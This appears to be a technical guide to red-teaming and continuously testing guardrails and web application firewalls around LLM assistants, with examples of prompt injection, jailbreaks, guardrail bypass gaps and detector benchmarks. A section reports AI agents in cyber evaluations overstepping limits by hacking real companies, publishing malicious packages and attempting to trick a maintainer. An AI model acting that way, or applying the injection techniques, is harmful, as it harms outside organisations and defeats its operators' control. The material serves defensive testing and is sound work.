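# Testing AI guardrails and web application firewalls with red teaming and continuous testing

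## What guardrails and web application firewalls do in an AI application

A web application firewall (WAF) inspects web requests before they reach an application and blocks those that look like attacks. A guardrail is a separate check on what enters or leaves an AI model, or on the actions the model requests, and it can block, alter or log what it finds. Organisations that offer a chat assistant on a web page often run both, with the WAF at the edge of the site and the guardrails close to the model. Testers first need to know which traffic passes through each.

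The main attack specific to these applications is prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. This injection is indirect because it arrives in a document and the candidate never touches the recruiter's system. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its rules forbid. For example, a user might persuade a shop's assistant to play a character with no restrictions, then have it write insults.

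Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection ranked first for the third time running in the risk list of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. Recorded incidents remain fairly few, which could mean that attacks are rare or that detection is poor.

### One request, from browser to reply

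A shop might have a customer-service assistant that can look up orders. When a customer types a question about a late parcel, the browser sends it to the shop as an HTTP request, the kind of message browsers normally send to websites. Checks in the browser can't be relied on for security, because an attacker can skip the web page and send requests from a script.

The WAF next inspects the request's address, headers and body for signs of known attacks, such as fragments of database commands. It can also count the requests from one source. If the WAF misses an attack, the application's own code is exposed to it. An attacker might read the customer database without involving the model, or flood the assistant with requests and run up the shop's computing bill.

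The application then identifies the customer. If it gets this wrong, every later check uses the wrong identity. The application next passes the message to the input guardrail, which looks for injections and jailbreaks, and often for card numbers or other personal data that the shop does not want to send to a model provider. If hostile text gets past the guardrail, the harm it can do depends on what the model can access.

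Many assistants also fetch documents, such as the returns policy or product reviews, and add them to the model's input, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. The application needs to check whether the customer may see each passage and whether the passage contains hidden instructions. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* treats a search component that returns unauthorised passages as a failure even if the model then declines to use them, because the data has already crossed the security boundary. If the second check misses hidden instructions in a product review, the reviewer can steer the assistant in another customer's conversation. Microsoft's content filter for models on its Azure cloud can detect such indirect attacks only if the developer has marked off the documents with delimiters, so the check can be switched on and still do nothing.

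The model now receives the shop's instructions, the documents and the question as one stream of text. Its training gives it some resistance to attack, but David C argues that current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data. If the model goes wrong here, it may write a false answer or request an action.

To find the parcel, the model emits a tool call, a structured request that the application's code carries out. Before the code runs, a check should confirm that the assistant may use this tool, that the parameters are well formed, and that the order belongs to the logged-in customer. Red Hat, the software company, advises that tools verify authorisation themselves and never rely on the model for it. Missing a bad request at this point does the most harm, because the assistant may disclose someone else's address, or issue a refund if it has a tool for that.

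The tool's output goes back into the model's input, and an order record can contain text that outsiders wrote, such as a delivery note. The output needs the same checks as a retrieved document, because a missed prompt injection can trigger further tool calls.

The output guardrail runs last and checks the draft reply for personal data, secrets and forbidden content. If it misses any of these, they reach the customer, and if it misses a working script, the script reaches the browser. The guardrail may also catch a problem too late. Any refund has already gone through, and if the assistant streams its reply piece by piece, as Microsoft's service can, the customer may have read the first half before the filter cuts off the rest.

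### How a WAF decides

Most WAF rules are signatures, patterns that match a known form of attack or a breach of web conventions. A single match may not be enough to block a request. OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring* describes how version 3 of the Core Rule Set, a widely used collection of such rules, adds points to a running total for each match: 5 for a critical match, 4 for an error, 3 for a warning and 2 for a notice. For example, a header that should give the length of a message but contains something other than digits scores 5. After the request rules have run, the WAF blocks any request whose total has reached the inbound threshold, which is 5 by default. It scores the response separately, against a default threshold of 4. Blocking a response does not undo the request, because the application has already fully processed it.

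With the default settings, one critical match blocks a request, two notices let it pass, and three notices block it. Raising the threshold weakens protection against some attacks more than others. More than fifty rules cover SQL injection (inserting database commands into a form field), so a real SQL injection attack easily scores 15 or 20 points. A rare protocol attack may match only one rule and score 5. With a threshold of 7, the WAF would still block the SQL injection but let the protocol attack through.

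Lowering the threshold also has a drawback, because it can block legitimate requests. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, offers thresholds of 60, 40 and 25 in its own version of these rules, and warns that at 25 ordinary file uploads may trigger a block. The threshold at which a team runs a detector is its operating point. A tester should check it in the live configuration, because operators commonly start a new installation in blocking mode with a threshold as high as 10,000 and lower it over time. Until they lower it, the WAF stops almost nothing even though it is set to block.

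Rate limits count requests rather than inspect their content. In *Cloudflare announces Firewall for AI*, an early announcement of a WAF for language models, Molteni recommends capping requests per IP address or access key, because models are expensive to run and an attacker can do damage just by sending many requests.

### How guardrails decide

The simplest guardrails are pattern rules, which match text in a fixed format, such as card numbers or email addresses. They are fast and always return the same result for the same input. agentgateway, a gateway between applications and models, can run them in sequence with slower checks.

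For free-form text, vendors use small classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, its guardrail product uses Llama Guard 3 8B for thirteen categories of harmful content and a much smaller model for prompt injection. Llama Guard typically adds about half a second to each request. Microsoft's classifiers grade harmful content as safe, low, medium or high, and customers choose the grade at which filtering starts. A buyer should ask which category a given classifier covers, because general-purpose guard models mainly target harmful content, according to *AgentWatcher* (2026), a paper on detecting prompt injection. Harmful content in that sense doesn't include a polite request for another customer's order. The paper also reports that existing injection detectors weaken considerably as the text gets longer.

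A larger language model can also act as the checker. The developer writes the policy in plain words, and the checker returns a verdict with a reason. When MLflow's gateway blocks a request this way, the error message includes the guardrail's name and the reason, which helps honest users and presumably also someone probing for gaps. This kind of checker handles cases that no pattern covers, but it also reads the attacker's text, which can manipulate it just as it can manipulate the model it guards.

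Permission checks on tools avoid that weakness because they don't interpret language. Ordinary code compares the requested action with the logged-in customer's rights, so a customer can't open someone else's order even if they persuade the model to try. OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing these checks by sending crafted calls directly to them, without the model. A rule that exists only in the model's instructions would fail this test.

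Any check that estimates whether a message is an attack will miss some attacks and flag some harmless messages. If a team sends 200 attacks and the guardrail flags 170, its detection rate is 85%. If the team sends 1,000 harmless messages and the guardrail flags 20, its false-positive rate is 2%. One of those 20 might come from a customer who asked the assistant to ignore an earlier message because it had the wrong order number. At that rate, a shop that receives 50,000 harmless messages a day would turn away 1,000 of them.

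Checks can also time out or crash. A check fails open if traffic then passes without inspection, and fails closed if traffic stops. Microsoft's filter fails open when it is down or too slow. The request completes unfiltered, and the application has to check the result for an error note. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for AI models, also lets requests continue by default when a guardrail service breaks. LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* integration fails closed by default and returns an error. Cloudflare's product fails closed for categories set to "block" and open for those set to "flag", so a team that moves from a trial in flag mode to full blocking also changes what happens in an outage. Attackers have a reason to overload a check that fails open, but when a check fails closed, a fault in the guardrail disrupts the whole assistant.

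The timing of a guardrail's checks matters even when the guardrail works correctly. TrueFoundry's gateway finishes redacting personal data, then validates the input while the model is already running. A tester would want to know whether a tool call can go out before validation finishes.

### Why neither replaces the other

In Molteni's example, a bank's website accepts a short list of operations, such as showing a balance or making a transfer, and a WAF can check requests against that list. But a chat box accepts any sentence, and a request carrying a jailbreak is still valid, normally structured HTTP because the attack lies in what the words mean. Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)*, add that some attacks build up over many messages, each harmless by itself, while a WAF checks each request separately.

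They work for NeuralTrust and are arguing for a new class of product, and their claim about memory is somewhat too strong. Rate limits already count across requests, and SecureIQLab, a testing company, lists WAFs as having limited awareness of sessions in the comparison table of its plan for assessing AI security products, *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026). But David C, who has no product to defend, reaches much the same view about language. Blocking known phrases fails because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Some vendors, including Cloudflare, now add language detection to the WAF itself.

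Guardrails cannot replace a web application firewall either. A classifier that reads only chat messages never examines a malformed header or a flood of requests. The model's output can be unsafe even when the conversation looked innocent. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes how attackers can use a model to influence databases, browsers and internal services. These attacks usually exploit an existing weakness in the application, which trusts the model's text and runs it as a query or displays it as a web page. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian looked through the checks available in Guardrails AI, a framework for building guardrails, and found that most did not apply to their cases, with the exception of one for database queries.

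Their experiment, run in April 2026, tested whether an attacker could make a concert-ticket assistant with a tool for fetching web addresses fetch addresses inside the company's own network. They tested seven models, with ten trials per scenario. Without extra protection, at least one direct attack worked against five of the models, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all of them. Adding instructions to fetch only from a list of permitted addresses and refuse all others stopped every direct attack. However, these instructions did not protect one model, Llama 3.3 70B, when the attack was planted in a customer review. The attack succeeded in all ten trials with the instructions and in six of ten without them. The ten trials ran within a single conversation and so were not independent, which makes the difference weak evidence that the instructions did harm.

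A WAF filtering incoming traffic would have been unlikely to help, because the review was ordinary prose and the forbidden fetch started inside the server. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's first recommendation is to have the application code build the address itself from a validated event number, backed by network rules that block internal destinations.

### Four activities that share the name of testing

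When a supplier reports that it has "tested the guardrails", it may mean any of four activities, and they support different conclusions.

Penetration testing is an authorised attack on the application and its infrastructure to find conventional weaknesses. A tester of the shop's assistant might alter a web request to see whether the site returns another customer's order. AI red teaming is an authorised attack on the AI system, by hand or with automated tools, to find its failures. The tester might plant an instruction in a product review to see whether the assistant reveals the same order. OWASP's manual for AI red teaming covers safety and robustness as well as security, so an abusive reply counts as a finding even if no data leaks. OWASP AI Exchange advises combining red teaming with conventional testing, because the server behind a tool can have ordinary web flaws.

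Benchmark testing runs a fixed set of inputs with known correct answers and produces a score. It is easy to repeat and useful for comparing two versions of a guardrail, but the score covers only the kinds of attack in the set.

Production monitoring looks for signs of attacks in real traffic and sends none of its own. Red Hat lists spikes in refusals, unusual sequences of tool calls and repeated probing of the same boundary as signs. David C suggests recording failed tool calls in particular, since an attacker will probably need several attempts to succeed. Real traffic isn't labeled as attacks or normal use, and an attack that nobody noticed looks like normal use in the logs, so monitoring alone cannot provide a detection rate.

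Whatever mix of these a team chooses, the results have to show whether the defence stops attacks in the deployed system with its current settings, whether it lets normal work through, including oddly worded requests from honest customers, and whether it still does both after changes. The shop will rewrite its instructions, add documents and connect new tools. Some changes will also come from outside. Cloudflare, for example, tells customers that it may update the model underneath its guardrail.

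## Setting the scope and making the test safe

Before attacking the shop's assistant, the test team should write down what the shop could lose, how hostile text could get in, which threats to try and what the team has permission to do. Three OWASP documents can help. OWASP AI Exchange describes a procedure that runs from setting objectives to retesting after fixes. The Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks risks, which helps the team choose threats. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) divides an exercise into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation.

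Persistence is probably the easiest phase to leave out. An attack persists if it keeps working after the attacker has left. For example, a hostile product review stays in the search index until someone removes it, so a tester should check whether it still affects other customers the next day. OWASP AI Exchange also recommends confirming that a deleted document is gone from the index and from any cached results, which matters when the team cleans up after the test.

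### What to protect and how text gets in

The shop's assets include customers' orders and addresses, the power to issue refunds, the keys its tools use, and the money it spends on the model. For each asset, the team writes down an outcome the shop would not accept, precisely enough that two people would agree on whether it had happened. For example, the team would write "The assistant shows a customer any part of someone else's order" rather than "data leak", which is too vague to test.

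What counts as harm depends on the business. OWASP AI Exchange gives the example of a car dealership's chatbot quoting a price, which is serious if the price is legally binding. The shop should check whether a refund promised by its chatbot would be binding too. Under the AI Exchange procedure, a system fails the test when the harm is too severe to accept given how likely the attack is. Testers should assume that attackers already know the attack, so the likelihood is high wherever an attacker can type straight into the system. For indirect injection, the likelihood depends on whether an attacker could change a document or record the system reads without anyone noticing. If an attack succeeds but sets off an alert, the shop may still accept the risk because staff can respond in time. The scope should record whether those staff know about the test, since they will react faster than usual if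 they expect an attack.

The team then lists every channel through which outsiders' text can reach the model. Besides chat messages, the shop's assistant may read uploaded photos of damaged goods, product reviews, delivery notes, the courier's tracking messages and customers' chosen account names. For each channel, the team notes who can write to it. Anyone can post a review, but changing the returns policy requires a staff login, so a test that plants text in the policy assumes a much stronger attacker. OWASP AI Exchange advises introducing hostile documents through the access an attacker would realistically have, and it treats an untested route as a finding in itself.

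The Top 10 helps the team catch threats it hasn't thought of. OWASP (2026) published the current edition on 3 August. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the ten risks in order as prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency (giving a system more power to act than it needs), supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption (letting users run up costs), misinformation, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the search behind retrieval), and improper output handling.

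The ranking describes applications in general, so a team shouldn't simply test the top five. Improper output handling comes last, but it matters to a shop that displays replies in a web page. A shop that trains no models can reasonably leave out training data poisoning, which comes fifth, if it says so in the report. The ranking is also based mainly on a community vote. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that OWASP analysed real incidents for the first time, 7,714 of them, and that the vote and the incident data disagreed in places.

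Finally, someone with authority over the system signs a document that names the exact targets, dates, accounts, and permitted and forbidden actions. Without this document, a tester who looks up another customer's order may be breaking the law.

### Testing what customers actually use

OWASP AI Exchange recommends sending attacks to the system's own interface instead of directly to the model, with the same model version, instructions, tools, permissions and configuration as in production. Pasting the shop's instructions into the model provider's test page and attacking that is quick, but the results could be wrong. The shop's input guardrail might block an attack that works on the test page, and an attack that fails there might succeed against the real assistant, which also reads reviews and can issue refunds.

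The test system's settings matter as much as its components. If the WAF blocks at a score of 5 in the test system and at 10,000 in production, a good test result is very weak evidence that production is protected. The test account should have an ordinary customer's rights, because a staff account may be allowed to see every order, and testing with it wouldn't show whether customers can too.

For indirect attacks, OWASP AI Exchange suggests putting the hostile document through the real intake process and confirming that a search retrieves it before checking how the model responds. Otherwise, a team may credit the guardrail with stopping an attack when the document was never retrieved. Some channels, such as the courier's feed, may need a test interface that passes the text through the same filters as real data.

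Testing single components still helps to locate faults and shows whether each part can work, but the team also needs to know whether the assembled system works.

### Checking the path before attacking it

OWASP AI Exchange advises first confirming that each control works under normal conditions. Otherwise, testers can't tell whether a control failed under attack or was never running. Four checks on the path cover most of this, and each takes far less time than an attack campaign.

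A guardrail may be set to log violations without blocking them. TrueFoundry's Audit mode does this, and TrueFoundry recommends starting a rollout with it. If a team forgets to change the mode later, the guardrail will continue to let violations through. Cloudflare lets customers set each category of harmful content to flag, ignore or block, separately for prompts and responses, so one successful block proves little about the other settings. For each category and direction, the tester can send a harmless message that the rule must catch, such as a dummy card number, and check both the reply and the log.

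Some requests may reach the model without passing the guardrail. With LiteLLM's Vigil Guard integration, callers have to name the guardrail in every request unless the operator has set it to run by default. The shop's chat page may name the guardrail while a nightly job that summarises reviews does not. API7, another gateway, never runs guardrails on its routes for uploading and downloading files, whatever the settings, and its usage records don't show the gap. Testing an isolated copy of the assistant won't expose a forgotten job in production, so the team has to list every key that can call the model and find out who uses it. Comparing the number of requests on the model provider's bill with the number in the guardrail's log can also reveal requests that bypassed the guardrail. WAFs can have a similar gap when requests are too large for them to inspect in full.

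The test should check whether the protection covers actions as well as text. LangWatch, which also sells a gateway, tells customers who need to control tool calls to check the arguments of those calls or add a separate guardrail. The tester should request a forbidden action and then look in the order system to see whether it happened, because a refusal in the chat doesn't show that the action was blocked.

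When a guardrail fails, it can let traffic through ("fail open") or block it ("fail closed"), but these labels in a product's settings can mislead because the product may treat different failures differently. Cisco's *Fail modes* lists three separate settings in its DefenseClaw product that use these terms. One applies when the gateway is unreachable and another when it returns a malformed answer, and both let traffic through by default. Fiddler's guardrail, by default, blocks traffic if the service is unreachable but lets it through if the service responds and one of its internal checks fails. A tester who only disconnects the service would see it fail closed and miss the second case.

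An outage test therefore needs at least three cases: the service is down, it is too slow, and it returns an error or nonsense. In each case the tester sends a message that the guardrail normally blocks, then records whether it got through, what the customer saw and whether anyone received an alert. The tester should also know how long the system waits for a check. LangWatch waits up to five seconds for a check on a whole request but only 50 milliseconds for one on a piece of a streamed reply. A failure may show up only in the logs. LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* describes a check that fails open by default and logs a status showing that the guardrail did not respond. If nobody watches for that status, the shop could run unprotected for days.

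Heavy traffic can cause the same failure without any fault in the service. Pan (2026), in *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, warns that teams often give a guardrail a fraction of the main model's capacity, so it is the first part to overload in a busy period. Pan recommends running load tests with the guardrails switched on.

### Protecting other people during the test

The safest way to test with production settings is to use an isolated copy of the assistant with the same configuration, invented customers, and simulators in place of the payment system and the courier. Testers still have to run some checks on the live system, such as the search for forgotten jobs, but these don't involve sending attacks.

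The team can plant dummy secrets in the copy, such as a fake access key in the instructions, a fake address in the order database, and a fake discount code in a staff document. If one turns up in a reply, the tester knows that data leaked, but nobody is harmed. If each place has a different value, the tester can also tell where the leak began. Invented web addresses should use endings reserved for testing, such as ".test", which nobody can register.

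Spending limits belong in the model provider's account, where a faulty test script can't bypass them. An assistant that calls tools in a loop can turn one message into dozens of paid requests. The test should also have its own account, because reaching the limit on one shared with the shop could take the real assistant offline.

Someone who is not running the test should be able to stop it by cancelling the keys and cutting the network connection. Closing the tester's laptop may not be enough, because jobs may keep running in the cloud. It is worth trying this shutdown once before the first attack.

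The shop can give permission to test only what it owns. Its cloud host, model provider, WAF supplier and guardrail vendor all carry the attack traffic, and any of them might mistake it for a real attack and suspend the account. Cloud hosts commonly restrict flooding tests. The team should ask each supplier in writing what it permits and whether it will use the test traffic to improve its product. If it does, a later test with the same attacks could make the product look better than it is.

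### When the tester is an AI agent

An AI agent can do much of a red team's work, choosing one attack after another for hours without a person approving each step. In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations while working in a similar way during tests of their hacking skills. Those companies weren't testing guardrails, but a team that tells an agent to break into the shop's assistant creates much the same situation.

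Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents. Each began as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had given them access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the company as real. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the time of the report had not noticed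 anything.

In September, Anthropic (2026) reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

Irregular, an outside testing firm that also worked for other companies, had built the evaluations. Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access and that the model "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service", according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). In one case Gemini guessed passwords, and in the other two it used credentials found in a public repository. It stopped once it identified the companies as real. Google said it had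 contacted those affected and worked with its testing partner on changes to the process.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, so a short trial run would almost certainly have missed the problem. Irregular also says it gave the models the target's internal addresses. Anthropic found that none of the prompts in its four incidents specified which systems were in scope or limited where the model could search. Both accounts can be true, because telling an agent where the target is doesn't forbid it to look elsewhere.

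In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but by September it had concluded that the models interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the later Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Better models reduce the risk, but a team can't rely on the agent to notice that it has left the test.

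Clearer instructions are not enough either. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed internet access in its own tests. OpenAI (2026) says that the prompt for those tests named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, including an attempt to trick a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it through general security monitoring, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

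The dependable control is a network limit that the agent cannot change. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside evaluators to allow connections only to the model's own interface by default, keep access keys outside the agent's environment, and verify the isolation before every evaluation. A team testing the shop's assistant would also allow connections to the isolated copy. It should then try to reach an outside website from inside the environment and confirm that the attempt fails. Anthropic also wants limits phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which can be false.

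Live monitoring provides a second layer of protection. According to Irregular, this is hard because the logs of an attack exercise are full of suspicious activity by design. An alarm for any connection to an unlisted address avoids that problem because it doesn't depend on intent. Anthropic found that one type of monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated.

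Anthropic recommends that evaluators make sure every task has a solution, because agents that get stuck tend to look for other routes. This is difficult when testing guardrails, since the agent's task may have no solution if the shop's guardrail works. The agent therefore needs a legitimate way to give up and a cap on attempts. In the January incident, the model broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

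All these models ran without the safeguards that normally accompany a public release. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A team that uses an ordinary public model keeps such filters, though they may also block some legitimate test work. Using a version with fewer safeguards requires stricter isolation to compensate.

### A sample scope for the order assistant

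The figures below are illustrative, and a real shop would set its own.

| Item | What the parties agree |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out whether the defences prevent the outcomes below at their production settings, and whether honest customers still get help. |
| System | An isolated copy of the order assistant with the production model version, instructions, tools, WAF rules and guardrail thresholds. The platform team compares the two configurations on the first morning. |
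| Unacceptable outcomes | The assistant shows part of another customer's order, issues or promises a refund outside policy, reveals a planted secret, or sends a working script to the browser. One customer runs up more than £20 in model costs in an hour. |
| Channels | Chat box, photo uploads, account names, product reviews, delivery notes and simulated courier messages. |
| Threats | Prompt injection, information disclosure, excessive agency, unbounded consumption, hidden context exposure, retrieval weaknesses and improper output handling. |
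| Left out | Supply chain, training data, misinformation, and attacks on staff or suppliers. The final report lists these as untested. |
| Accounts and data | Four invented customers with ordinary rights, 200 invented orders, and a different dummy secret in each data store. No real customer data. |
| Checks before attacking | Confirm blocking in every category, list all keys that can call the model, attempt one forbidden tool action, and run the three outage cases. |
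| Limits | Two weeks, weekdays from 9:00 to 17:00, two messages a second at most, £500 on a separate model account. No flooding. |
| Testing agent | The platform team's firewall allows connections only to the test copy and the agent's model provider. Keys stay outside the agent's environment. The agent may give up, and stops after 50 attempts at any goal. |
| Permission | The head of online sales signs for the shop. The cloud host, model providers, WAF supplier and guardrail vendor confirm in writing. |
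| Stopping | The test lead or the on-call engineer can cancel all keys and cut the network. Both must do so if real customer data appears or the agent tries to contact an unlisted address. The shop informs any affected outsider the same day. |
| Alerts | On-call staff know the dates of the test but not the timing of individual attacks. |
| Clean-up | Testers delete planted reviews and notes, confirm that searches no longer return them, and close the test accounts. |

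## Building the attack set and the harmless set

A guardrail test needs attacks, to show what the guardrail misses, and harmless inputs, to show what it blocks by mistake. If the test contains only attacks, a guardrail that blocks everything gets a perfect score. Some real products come close to blocking everything. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested two openly available injection detectors on a large mix of public collections. Deepset's detector flagged 99.8% of attacks but also 82.4% of harmless texts. ProtectAI's detector flagged only 4.2% of harmless texts but caught just 8% of indirect injections.

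A lopsided test set can also lead a team to choose bad settings. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) evaluated a Polish safety classifier on a public benchmark in which 97% of the items concern crime. When they used that benchmark to choose thresholds, the classifier flagged every safe input as crime too.

### Collecting the attacks

OWASP AI Exchange recommends starting with a base set of known attacks from a repository or testing tool, then checking that it covers the main strategies. The team sets aside attacks whose success it would accept, but keeps them in case the organisation's view of the risk changes.

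Among the 18 public datasets Fomin lists, AdvBench and HarmBench contain direct requests for harmful content, and WildJailbreak contains jailbreaks. BIPIA contains instructions hidden in emails, tables and code, InjecAgent contains instructions hidden in tool responses, and Mosscap contains attempts to extract a password. InjecAgent and BIPIA are the closest match for the shop's order assistant, because it reads text that outsiders wrote.

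Public collections work poorly as the only source of attacks. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) argues that many contain old, repetitive templates that guardrail developers have already trained against. Collections from hacking games have a different bias, because players try to make a model print a set phrase rather than steal an order.

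Many recorded attacks also never worked. LLMail-Inject, a dataset of attempts from a Microsoft contest to attack an email assistant, records how far each attempt got, from the assistant retrieving the email to the attack fully succeeding. According to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026), 0.814% of attempts fully succeeded in the contest's first phase and 0.337% in the second. A team that uses such data should keep the outcome labels, because missing an attack that worked matters more than missing one that failed.

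The team then writes its own attacks. The scope already lists unacceptable outcomes and the channels through which outsiders' text arrives, so the team can write several attacks for each plausible combination of the two. For example, one attack might use a delivery note to get a refund, and another might use a review to get the planted discount code. OWASP AI Exchange advises placing attacks in low-ranked search results as well as top-ranked ones, because the system may reorder results before passing them to the model. These attacks are all fixed in advance, so attacks that adapt to the defence need a separate test.

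### Collecting the harmless inputs

The application's own traffic is the best source of harmless inputs. Le and colleagues at Singapore's government technology agency hand-picked 770 harmless messages from public-service chatbots and combined them with 159 generated attacks. The harmless messages include "False Positive Traps", legitimate instructions that resemble attacks because they are phrased as commands. The reported precision and recall for ProtectAI's detector imply that it flagged about 133 of the 770 harmless messages, or 17%, which is four times the rate Fomin found on general text.

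A random sample of the shop's traffic will contain few such traps, so the team should write more. A customer might ask whether the site stores card numbers safely, or paste in a suspicious email and ask if the shop sent it. A reviewer might describe a book about hacking. The team can also use existing collections such as NotInject, which consists of harmless texts containing words that often appear in injections. The team should report results for hard cases separately, as *PIDS-Bench* (2026) does, because mixing them with ordinary traffic would overstate how often customers get blocked.

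Harmless items should also have the same form as the attacks. Mozilla.ai's comparison of detectors, *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, took its attacks from BIPIA's emails and tables but its harmless items from a general collection of prompts, so a detector could score well partly by distinguishing emails from chat prompts.

In Fomin's experiments, a simple classifier correctly identified which dataset an item came from 96.6% of the time. Fomin also trained attack detectors on several models and scored how well they separated attacks from harmless texts, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The detectors scored above 0.99 when the training and test items came from the same datasets, but between 0.83 and 0.92 on a dataset left out of training.

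### Labels, privacy and duplicates

For *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), two people independently labelled each of 3,663 prompts to decide which were attacks, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between the first two was 0.91, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

Labellers need a written rule based on the guardrail's purpose. A shop customer who asks for a late refund because of a death in the family may be lying, but an injection guardrail can't detect that. The shop should label the message harmless and apply its refund rules to the request. Labellers should also check messages taken from real traffic, since some may be attacks that nobody noticed.

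Real messages contain names, addresses and sometimes card numbers. Replacing these with invented details in the same format is better than deleting them, because testing a guardrail that detects card numbers requires messages that contain them.

Privacy rules or contracts may forbid staff to read messages. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained a second model on public labelled data to predict whether a guardrail's decision on an unread message was right. For the weakest of three guardrails, the best predictor was correct 84% of the time, compared with 58% for assuming that every decision was right. Some rules bar even a model from reading the text. When the predictor received only a scrambled numerical fingerprint of each message, it gained at most three percentage points over that assumption, and for one guardrail it did slightly worse. Results also varied widely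 between datasets. A shop in this position could use such predictions to look for likely guardrail mistakes, but it would still need a labelled set, perhaps of messages that staff write in the style of customers.

Duplicates make a test set look larger than it is. Removing exact copies reduced the *COGNIT-Guard* collection to 3,551 prompts and revealed 28 attacks that were in both the training and test files. Near-copies matter too, because a team learns much less from fifty rewordings of one attack than from fifty different attacks. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) includes a search for near-copies across 16 benchmarks. If the team later divides the set, all rewordings of an attack should stay in the same part.

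### Languages and formats

The set should cover every language the shop's customers use, with attacks and harmless messages in each. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that two models' safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. On privacy, however, they did worse in English than in some other languages. To compare languages fairly, the team should translate the same items, because a lower score in Polish might otherwise mean that the Polish attacks were harder. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for not separating weaker safeguards from harder attacks. Fluent speakers should also write new items, since translated messages may not sound like real customers.

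Format can matter as much as language. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested detectors on the same web pages in several text formats. Converting a page to Markdown lowered detection by about 14 to 16 percentage points for three types of attack, even though the pages still contained the full attack. The team should therefore save each item exactly as the application passes it to the guardrail.

### Replaying tool calls to get reliable labels

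Tool outputs are harder to collect than chat messages. Real outputs may contain hidden attacks, and a model that chooses the tool calls may choose different ones each time. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) avoids both problems by leaving the model out.

Liu used AgentDojo and τ-bench, two simulated environments for testing AI agents. Both supply a list of correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls with a script and recorded 339 outputs from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. The environments contained no attacks, so every output was harmless.

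Next, Liu planted published attacks in the data and ran the same calls again. In τ-bench, the attacks went into product names, which a marketplace seller could write. Liu labelled an output injected if it differed from its clean version, and harmless if it didn't. In an earlier attempt, the labels came from searching each output for the attack text. AgentDojo changes the line breaks in long text, so the search missed one attack, and every output containing it was labelled harmless. That error would have made correct detections look like false alarms.

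Liu tested fifteen detectors and two general-purpose models that acted as judges and also saw the user's request. The table shows seven of the detectors, with false-positive rates at each detector's default threshold. For the detection rates, Liu set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless items in the same set.

| Detector | False positives, AgentDojo | False positives, τ-bench | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | Detection, BIPIA |
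|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
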